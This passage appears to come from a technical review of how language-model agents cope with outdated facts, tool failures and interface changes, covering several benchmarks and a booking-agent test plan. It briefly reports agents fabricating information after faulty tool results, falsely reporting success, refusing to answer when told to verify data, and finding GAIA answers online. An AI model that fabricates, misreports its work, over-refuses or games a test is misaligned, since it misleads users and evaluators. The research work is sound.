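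A summary that keeps the time and source next to each changeable fact would avoid some of this but use a few more tokens. To measure the effect of summarizing, a tester could change the fare after the first search, run the booking with and without a summary, and count how often the agent searches again before it pays.

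## Superseded facts that remain in the context

An agent can also act on an old value when the new one is already in its context. Suppose a user says on Monday that a meeting is at 3 o'clock, and on Tuesday that it has moved to 4. Both messages are in the conversation when the agent writes the invitations, but it still puts 3 o'clock. Refreshing tool results helps with changes the agent never saw, but it doesn't help here because the agent already has the right time.

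The change to 4 o'clock is an explicit update, since the user names the fact and gives its new value. An update can also be implied. For example, a user who trains at a gym near home in Boston might mention weeks later that movers have delivered the furniture to a new flat in Chicago. The user doesn't mention the gym, but an agent that plans tomorrow's workout at the Boston gym has failed to infer that the user no longer lives near it.

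### Old values and long contexts

A conversation with eight versions of a fact is usually longer than one with a single version, and models tend to make more mistakes in long contexts, whatever those contexts contain. A fair test of whether outdated values cause mistakes therefore needs a control of the same length without those values.

In the simplest test by Guo and colleagues, a list assigns several numbers to one variable, one after another, and unrelated lines keep the total length fixed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was almost always right when the variable had only one value. With two old values before the current one, its accuracy was 91% in lists of 20 lines and 70% in lists of 80. With eight old values, accuracy fell to 51% and 38%, respectively. Longer lists made the problem worse but caused few errors by themselves. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right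 variable.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that models' accuracy falls log-linearly as overwritten values accumulate, so each doubling of the number of overwritten values lowers accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Accuracy fell even though the current values came just before the question, and telling the models to ignore earlier input helped little.

Recent reasoning models handle simple updates much better than older models. In conversations with 256 old values of one record, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, gave an old value for 32 of the 36 questions but made no mistakes in the controls, where no values were overwritten.

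Another control replaces the old value with unrelated text of similar length. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one about the same fact. The first version contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones. The second had the obsolete statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first version and 33 in the second. Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65. All 50 wrong answers were the obsolete value.

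Age may not be the only reason for these errors. The benchmark's facts are invented, and the obsolete version often matches common knowledge. For example, the latest statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete one names Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order or using unfamiliar names to separate the effect of age from that of familiarity. The first version was also easier because only one statement concerned the question, so the model never had to apply the rule about numbers.

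The same study shows that extra text does some harm by itself. With about 34 retrieved statements instead of four, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 26 to 23 on the 26 questions without an obsolete version, and from 19 to 9 on the 74 with one. The latest statement was present every time.

### Conversations and agent logs in CICM

Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), extends the test to conversations and agent logs. Its main set has 1,200 conversations about a user's preferences in music, meals and ways of learning. To build each one, a program:

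1. chooses the preference that the final question will ask about, its current value and between one and six old values;
2. arranges these updates among filler messages and changes to the other preferences, and in half of the conversations mentions the most recent old value again near the end;
3. inserts the values into message templates that GPT-4.1 wrote;
4. adds the question, and later classifies the model's answer as the current value, an old value, a value of another preference or something else.

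Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 conversations and an old one in 589. Some of the old answers were reasonable, because the repeated mention had the user say "I am still thinking about" the old choice, which could mean a change of mind. When the researchers reworded the mention to say that the choice was no longer current, Qwen's accuracy on those 600 conversations rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 80% to 99%. Qwen still gave an old value in about a quarter of them, while GPT-4o never did.

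The agent logs are much harder. Each describes 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots in a warehouse or a software release system. A completed handoff moves the contents of two to four slots around a cycle, while test runs and aborted handoffs change nothing. The model must work out which item is in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18. Nine of Opus's failures were due to the limit on output length. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents.

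That list is far shorter than the log and leaves nothing to work out, so it doesn't control for length. A small check on four other logs does this better. Sol failed all four in their original form, but solved all four when the researchers marked every handoff as cancelled, which kept the prompt the same length. It also solved them when an accurate list of the contents appeared before the last 512 operations. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, but the cause could be the long calculation as easily as a tendency to answer with old values. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of such a tendency, because there are only 16 items and, after hundreds of handoffs, nearly every item will have been in every slot.

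The same kind of explicit update caused little trouble on tasks closer to office work. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had to book suppliers or schedule sessions after up to 96 instructions, some of which replaced or withdrew earlier ones. Each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 runs. The other runs produced badly formatted or cut-off answers, or were lost to provider errors. No readable answer relied on an outdated instruction.

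### The current value inside the model

A model that answers with an old preference may have lost the current one, or it may still encode it but fail to select it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current preference from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They tested the probe only on conversations it wasn't trained on.

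When the models answered with an old value, probes still gave the current one, out of 21 possible values, an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3% to 6%. The current value was therefore still represented in the models, although a probe can also read patterns that don't influence a model's answer.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They paired 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong with versions it got right. The successful versions had the same values in the same positions, but the earlier lines assigned them to different variables. They then copied internal activity from the successful run into the failed one. Activity from the late layers restored 78% of the difference in answer scores, while the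 early and middle layers restored none. Replacing only the old values' attention keys, which help determine how much attention those values receive, restored 49%.

A simplified one-layer model shows how old values can win together even when none of them beats the current value alone. If *s_c* is the attention score of the current value, *s₁* to *s_k* are the scores of the *k* old values and *T* is a temperature, then:

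P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

If the current value receives four times as much weight as each old value, it outweighs a single old value 4 to 1, but eight old values together outweigh it 2 to 1.

The evidence that attention causes the errors is strongest for Qwen2.5-7B and for Pythia-160M, a very small model. Removing selected attention components from Pythia corrected 38% of its old-value errors, compared with 9% for random removals. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in failed answers than in correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance. The researchers had no access to the internal activity of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unknown whether attention also contributes to their failures on the logs.

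Guo and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly. Software identified the current and old values in each conversation and, as the model began its answer, raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. For comparison, they added a written reminder of the current value before the question. The table shows accuracy on 960 conversations.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Written reminder |
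|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed adjustment) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed adjustment) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

In the first five models, where the software tailored the change to each input, it preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Similar random changes had no such benefit. This shows that attention can control which value these models select, but it doesn't prove that attention caused each original error. Some of those errors came from the ambiguous wording. The software also had to identify the correct value first, so it could have answered the question itself.

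### Implied updates in STALE

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests implied updates with 400 scenarios and three questions about each. For each scenario, a language model wrote an early remark by a user and a later one that makes it outdated without openly contradicting it, and human experts reviewed the pairs. Each remark appears in a separate chat session, and unrelated sessions extend the history to as many as 150,000 tokens.

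In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and has to commute differently. The Boston gym example would belong to this second half.

The three questions test different abilities:

- Noticing: asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, the model should recognize that this is outdated.
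- Resisting: asked for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", it should reject the premise.
- Acting: asked for a commute plan, with no mention of the bike or the injury, it should plan around the injury.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with same-fact scenarios before the slash and linked-fact scenarios after it. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that both use GPT-4o-mini.

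| System | Noticing | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models did far worse when the question assumed the old fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of same-fact changes when asked directly, but it rejected the false premise in only 30% of those scenarios. A test with only direct questions about whether a fact is still true would therefore greatly overestimate how well an agent handles ordinary requests, which often contain such assumptions.

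With LightMem, the agent often failed even when the search found the newer remark. For the direct and false-premise questions, the search returned that remark in 77.5% of cases. When it was available, the agent failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions. The system could have dealt with the conflict earlier, when it stored the newer remark. It found the older remark at that point in 60.5% of cases, but judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update.

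STALE doesn't test the same conflicts in a short history, so its scores don't separate the effect of outdated facts from the difficulty of long contexts. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) partly controls for length by giving GPT-5.4 mini only the relevant sessions from each scenario. The model still passed only 28.3% of the questions. A short context therefore doesn't guarantee success, although a proper comparison would test the same model at both lengths.

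Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, which is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Every scenario contains an outdated belief, so a model that called every old fact outdated would do well on the direct questions. Adding matched scenarios in which the old fact still holds would reveal this behavior.

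### Stale notes and model size

When a stored note conflicts with current information, an agent has to decide which to trust. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied how four small Qwen3 models make this choice. In a typical prompt, a calendar entry under the heading "current context" gives Room B for a meeting, but a stored note gives Room A. The model chooses among three options, and the calendar is always right. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

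| Stored note | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most misleading version, with a newer date | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The larger models ignored plain notes but were the most easily misled by notes that looked recent. Hu and Ramachandran separated the causes by varying four features in every combination:

- Dating the note later than the calendar entry raised reliance on it by 52 to 56 points in the two larger models and by 15 to 26 in the two smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough.
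- Removing the label that identified the text as a note raised reliance by 23 to 39 points.
- An official-sounding source raised it by 11 to 14 points.
- Putting the note first raised reliance by 22 points in the smallest model but lowered it by 11 to 14 in the two larger ones.

A newer date also strongly affected the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but position had no clear effect on the smallest Llama model.

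The note's newer date is misleading and the benchmark treats the calendar as correct, so preferring the newer entry is a mistake here, though it is usually sensible. The larger models probably did worse because they read the dates more accurately, as a separate test of date reading suggests. In practice, software may stamp an old fact with the date on which it was last copied or summarized, making it look new.

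In another of the paper's tests, the prompt contained only the outdated note, and models of every size relied on it 92% to 100% of the time. They had no evidence that the note was wrong, so this result shows that they use their memory, not that they ignore updates. When the memory held both values, the two smaller models followed the old one half the time, and the two larger models did so at most 1% of the time. All these models are small, so the trend may not continue in frontier models.

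The three smaller models followed the outdated item more often when the researchers presented it as a document than when they presented it as a memory, so the effect wasn't specific to memory. The same tests could therefore apply to old search results and files.

### Overwriting, dating and restating

One remedy is to mark old facts as outdated when new information arrives, before any question depends on them. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues propose, extracts possible changes from each new session and searches for stored facts that those changes might affect, including linked ones such as the route to work after a move. It uses a language model to keep, retire or replace each fact, or mark it as unknown. The agent answers only from facts that are still active.

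CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly because it detected outdated beliefs and rejected false premises. It passed only 32% to 43% of the questions that required acting on the new state, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro passed without a memory system. The benchmark also doesn't show how often CUPMem retires a fact that is still true.

An agent that keeps its own notes can also lose an update altogether when it rewrites them. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 78 questions about facts that had changed during real conversations. The model answered 92% correctly with the full text, but 77% when it had to rely on a 300-character note that it rewrote after each session. Many of the errors came from missing facts. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, the model replied that it had no information about her.

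In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% with about two sessions to 28% with about 48. Allowing the note to be 24 times as long left accuracy at 28%, but with only 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Patel's questions also covered only facts that had changed, so the results don't show whether updates are harder to keep than facts that stayed the same.

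Storing a date and source with each fact preserves the history and lets the model choose which fact to use. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, this raised accuracy from 41% to 95% in the largest model and from 49% to 79% in the smallest. Removing the outdated item raised accuracy to 100% in the largest model and 95% in the smallest. Removal helps weak models more than dates do, but the software has to identify which item is outdated. Dates also help less with implied updates, since an old date on "I cycle to work" doesn't show that the user has stopped. A validity period would need an end date, which a person or program would have to infer from a later statement, such as the user mentioning a broken leg.

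Restating the current value just before the agent needs it takes only a sentence, and the CICM results show that it can help a great deal. But even with the reminder, the two Llama models gave wrong answers in about a third of cases. For implied updates, Sun and He compared restating with a method that needs more computation on 100 STALE scenarios. Giving the model a timeline of the user's current circumstances raised accuracy from 37% to 52%. Checking the model's draft answer against those circumstances and rewriting it where necessary raised accuracy to 68%.

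Checking the draft is difficult because an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. A list of weekend ideas may be full of places in Seattle without saying that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 examined only what a draft stated or assumed, it found the outdated belief in 88% of answers to direct questions, but in only 38% of answers to open-ended requests. StateAuditor, Sun and He's system, also lists the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits each one.

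With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, accuracy on all 400 scenarios was 39.5% without StateAuditor, 68.6% with an early version and 73.6% with the final one. The checks added about five seconds to an answer. The final version also rewrote 80% of answers in a set where nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that only repaired outdated answers cut this to 3% and still scored 72.3%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor brought no measurable gain.

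Training could reduce the need for such checks. Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it for answering with the current value from its own short notes. The trained model answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly (16.7%), up from 7 (9.0%) before training. This result comes from a single training run, and the gain would not be statistically significant at the 5% level if the trained model lost even one of the seven answers it originally got right. The model may also have learned only to take better notes in general, which a test on unchanged facts could reveal.

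## Tests that combine several kinds of variation

A deployed agent can encounter a changed page, a failed call and outdated information in the same run, and each can make the others worse. If an airline redesigns its booking form, the agent may need more steps to find the confirm button, and each extra step could time out. While the agent retries, the fare it read earlier becomes more likely to be out of date. Each retry also leaves more old text in the context.

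In the *StressWeb* tests, pop-ups lengthened the average run from 62 steps to 73, and the unannounced double-click rule lengthened it to 91. If each step had a 1% chance of a fault, the share of runs with at least one fault would rise from 46% to 52% with pop-ups and to 60% with the double-click rule.

Two changes can also cause less harm together than their separate effects suggest. An agent that repeats a search after a timeout gets a newer fare, so the timeout can lead it to replace outdated information. And a run that has already failed because of the new form can't fail again because of the timeout.

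To find out whether the losses from two changes add up, a tester has to run the agent with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. Suppose an agent books correctly 90% of the time on the old site, 84% with a new form and 86% with a timeout. If the losses add up, it will score 80% with both. If it scores 72% instead, the combination lowers the score by another 8 percentage points, which statisticians call an interaction.

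Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test of a small open model showed no sign of an extra loss from combining changes. Three interface changes lowered its score by a total of 6.7 points when applied separately and by 5.0 points when applied together, a difference well within the noise. But all three changed the descriptions of tools, so the test doesn't show how a changed interface interacts with a timeout or an outdated fare.

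### The ReliabilityBench surface

Gupta designed *ReliabilityBench* to vary three things together: the number of runs *k*, the strength of rewording *ε* and the intensity of faults *λ*. The result is a surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = mean over tasks of pass^k at rewording level ε and fault level λ

At *ε* = 0.1, software replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the user's conditions. At 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. At *λ* = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. Half of those faults are timeouts and rate limits, and the rest are partial responses, changed data structures and stale data.

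The experiment used 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. Two kinds of agent ran each task twice at every combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and the Reflexion agent adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. That makes 480 runs for each of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old. A further 320 runs compared types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

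Rewording lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 95.0% to 88.8%, slightly less than it lowered Gemini's. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much to run.

Gupta also reports that Gemini's score fell from 96.9% with neither rewording nor faults to 84.0% with both. It is unclear whether this drop shows that the two effects compound. Only 80 of Gemini's runs had neither rewording nor faults, and 96.9% of 80 is 77.5, which is not a whole number of runs. The percentage does fit 155 successes in 160 runs, which suggests that the baseline includes runs with faults. The plot also labels its values as pass^2, although 96.9% is the paper's single-run success rate. Even with clear figures for all four combinations of rewording and faults, 80 runs in each would leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points on the estimated interaction between them.

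The paper summarizes each agent's surface as a single number, its volume, which is 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. In the formula, *ε* and *λ* range from 0 to 1, but the experiment stopped at 0.2 for both and tested only *k* = 2. The reported volume is therefore closer to an average over a few mild settings than to a volume over the full range. Because it is a single number, an agent that handles faults badly could also have the same volume as one that handles rewording badly.

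### The claim about rate limits

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. The evidence is 80 runs with each type of fault:

| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

The reported difference of 2.5 points between rate limits and mixed faults amounts to two runs out of 80. A success rate of 95% over 80 runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is larger. Even the gap between rate limits and timeouts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 80 runs repeat the same 20 tasks.

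Gupta also suggests that varied faults may help agents adapt, because agents did better with mixed faults than with rate limits alone. But the other three rows average 77.3 successes, so a simple mixture would produce about the 77 successes seen with mixed faults.

The paper's comparison of ReAct and Reflexion has the same weakness. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that chance could explain. The failed runs are more informative because they show that some agents abandoned the task after a rate-limit error instead of trying again. A developer can fix that without knowing exactly how often it happens.

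### High robustness scores in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested faults, format changes and rewording separately but on the same agents. The 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, attempted each GAIA question and each of the 26 verified airline tasks in *τ-bench* five times. The table summarizes the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online and averages them across the two benchmarks.

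| Measure | Lowest agent | Median agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency between runs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents cope well with technical failures but remain inconsistent between runs. The table doesn't show that ordinary variation between runs does more harm than faults, because the consistency and robustness scores use different scales. Over five runs, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have an outcome consistency of only about 0.71, whereas a robustness score of 0.71 would mean that the agent had lost more than a quarter of its accuracy.

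The fault scores also depend on the test software's own retries. The paper's text says that the agent may retry a failed call, but in the pseudocode the injector retries it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The injector puts a fault into 20% of calls, and all three retries fail for 10.5% of those, so the agent sees a fault on 2.1% of its calls. If the agent repeats a call, the injector draws again, so no fault persists and the repeat has a 97.9% chance of working.

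An agent that couldn't recover from any fault would still score well on such a test. If it made ten calls per task and failed whenever it received a fault, it would get through 81% of its runs without one. Its robustness score would be about 0.81, the same as the lowest in the table. With five calls per task, it would score 0.90. If the software matches the pseudocode, a score near 1 is weak evidence that an agent can handle failures.

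The test provides even less evidence about silent faults. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the injected faults. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which would reach the agent on about one call in 500. None of the injected faults is a complete, plausible response with a false value.

The format changes were also fairly mild. In one example, the flight database returns flightNumber instead of flight_number, writes 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM and wraps the record in an extra layer of data. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes don't include database migrations, new API versions or altered document layouts. The main test also left out the harshest of their three settings, which abbreviates field names and adds irrelevant text.

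In these tests too, a few tasks can noticeably change a score when the task set is small. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a format score of 0.894. That format score corresponds to a loss of 6.4 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 26 tasks.

Rewording produced the lowest robustness scores, but GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have changed some tasks. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and a published rewording was about the population of Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings could make a task harder, so a low score may partly reflect the added difficulty.

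Agents also sometimes found GAIA's answers online instead of solving the questions. Changes to search results would barely affect an agent that had found an answer file. For the final version of the study, Princeton blocked common copies of the benchmark and closed two other leaks.

### Why other studies found larger drops

The fault tests differ so much that their results don't really contradict one another.

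| Study | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly explicit, none persistent, on about 2% of calls | Median robustness score of 1.00 |
| Gupta | Mixed, on about 17.5% of calls | 77 of 80 runs succeeded |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Transient error | Success fell from 77% to 49% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permanent error | Success fell from 77% to 27% |
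| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Transient wrong value | Success fell from 77% to 6% |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent, affecting every tool | Average score fell by 60% |

Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the type of fault affects performance, because they tested the same model on the same tasks with each type, and the differences in results are far too large to be noise.

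Newer results on silent faults are consistent with this. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three frontier models on tasks that ask for a count. With silent faults and no protection, the models gave a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst. Sending every call twice helped only when the fault cleared between the two calls.

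The same study measured how such warnings affect accuracy when tools work normally, which Zhu and colleagues did not. Without faults, a warning lowered the frontier models' accuracy from 92.1% to 71.8%. Telling the models to check the data themselves cut wrong answers under faults to 4.5%, but accuracy without faults fell to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) used 30 tasks with real files, a database and a local web server. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of runs with faults ended with the agent confidently presenting made-up information. The fabrication began when an agent accepted faulty data the first time it received it, before any retry.

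Retries in the test software probably explain much of the Princeton result, although the evidence is a calculation rather than an experiment. Repeating the study with the injector's retries switched off would test this directly. Retries can't explain every high score, because Gupta's injector passed errors straight to the agent and most runs still succeeded. But those runs averaged only about four tool calls, so just over half would have encountered a fault. Zhu and colleagues' tasks took 5 to 11 calls and had a fault in every faulty condition.

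Model age explains little. Eight of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker have a fault score of 1.00, including three with accuracies below 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any of them, had the highest error rate under silent faults. Newer models may still recover better from a given fault, but a fair comparison needs the same tasks, faults and scaffold for every model.

The evidence can't yet separate the effects of changing tool formats from those of changing visual interfaces, because the Princeton agents read text, the agents in *StressWeb* also worked from screenshots, and the tasks were different. A test could give one agent the same booking task through an API and through a browser, with an equally large change to each. Matching the size of the changes would be hard, since a renamed field and a moved button have no common unit.

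Tests of renamed tools can differ in strictness. Rabanser and colleagues translated new parameter names back to the originals before each call. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), a study of agents trained on recorded runs, renamed actions such as "search" to "find" and returned an error if the agent used the old name. The error shows whether the agent read the current interface or relied on a name it remembered.

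### A test plan for 1,200 runs

Suppose a company wants to test its booking agent before launch and can do at most 1,200 runs on 40 tasks. The plan below is one reasonable way to allocate them.

| Setting | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 6 | 240 |
| Redesigned booking form | 4 | 160 |
| First flight search times out | 4 | 160 |
| First flight search returns a plausible wrong fare | 4 | 160 |
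| Fare changes after the agent reads it | 4 | 160 |
| Redesigned form and timeout | 4 | 160 |
| Timeout and changed fare | 4 | 160 |

Before using any of this budget, the tester should run a script of correct tool calls in every setting to confirm that the task is still possible and that the fault occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials meant to include them, but missing-tool faults occurred in only 71% of theirs, because some agents never called the missing tool. Timeouts also tended to come at step 2 and missing tools at step 5, so comparing the two also compares early faults with late ones. In the booking test, triggering both faults at the first flight search avoids this problem.

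The unaltered runs come first. If the agent succeeds on only half its attempts at an ordinary booking, the company should fix that before it redesigns any forms. Running each task six times also shows which bookings fail every time and which fail occasionally.

Next, the tester makes each of the four changes on its own. These include an error the agent can see and a wrong value it can't detect, because the two need different fixes. The tester should keep the scaffold's retries at their launch settings, but record both when the injector creates a fault and when the model receives one. If retries hide every timeout, the result shows that the scaffold handles timeouts, but not how the model would respond to them.

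The plan includes only two of the six possible pairs, both chosen because there is a specific reason to expect an interaction. A redesigned form may lengthen the run and leave the agent fewer steps for recovery. A timeout delays the booking, and the agent may then receive a newer fare or keep using an older one. Later tests could draw on the wider range in *AgentPerturb* (2026), which has three types of change to user messages, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions.

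For each comparison, the tester should change only what is being compared. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) matches the starting data, the software versions, the model and the fault schedule, so that only the interface differs. Mixing runs from the different settings in random order over the same few days also helps, because a hosted model's behaviour can change with server load.

If results vary between runs as much as they did in the SWE-bench Verified study, the measured difference between the unaltered site and the site with one change will have a standard error of about 3.4 points. With these 40 tasks, the plan can then reliably detect a drop of about 10 points or more. The standard error for an interaction is about 5 points, so the plan can reliably detect only an extra loss of about 14 points or more and would probably miss the 8-point interaction in the earlier example.

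A tester who mainly wants to study interactions could switch each of the four changes on or off at random in every run. The same 1,200 runs would cover all six pairs of changes and reduce the standard error for an interaction to about 3.8 points. But only about 75 runs would have nothing changed, and most would have several changes, making it harder to trace a failure to its cause. This design suits an agent that has already passed the simpler tests.

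The tester should be willing to abandon the plan halfway. If the new form alone lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, the 320 runs planned for pairs of variations are better used to test a repair.

The report on the test should include:

- the success rate in every setting, with an interval, and the number of successes for each task;
- how many runs met the fault, how many calls they made, and whether the scaffold or the model retried;
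- how often the agent bought a wrong or duplicate ticket, and how often it falsely reported success;
- the exact versions of the model, prompt, scaffold and tools.

Whether a result is good enough depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, so the company should keep some of its budget for testing after the launch.
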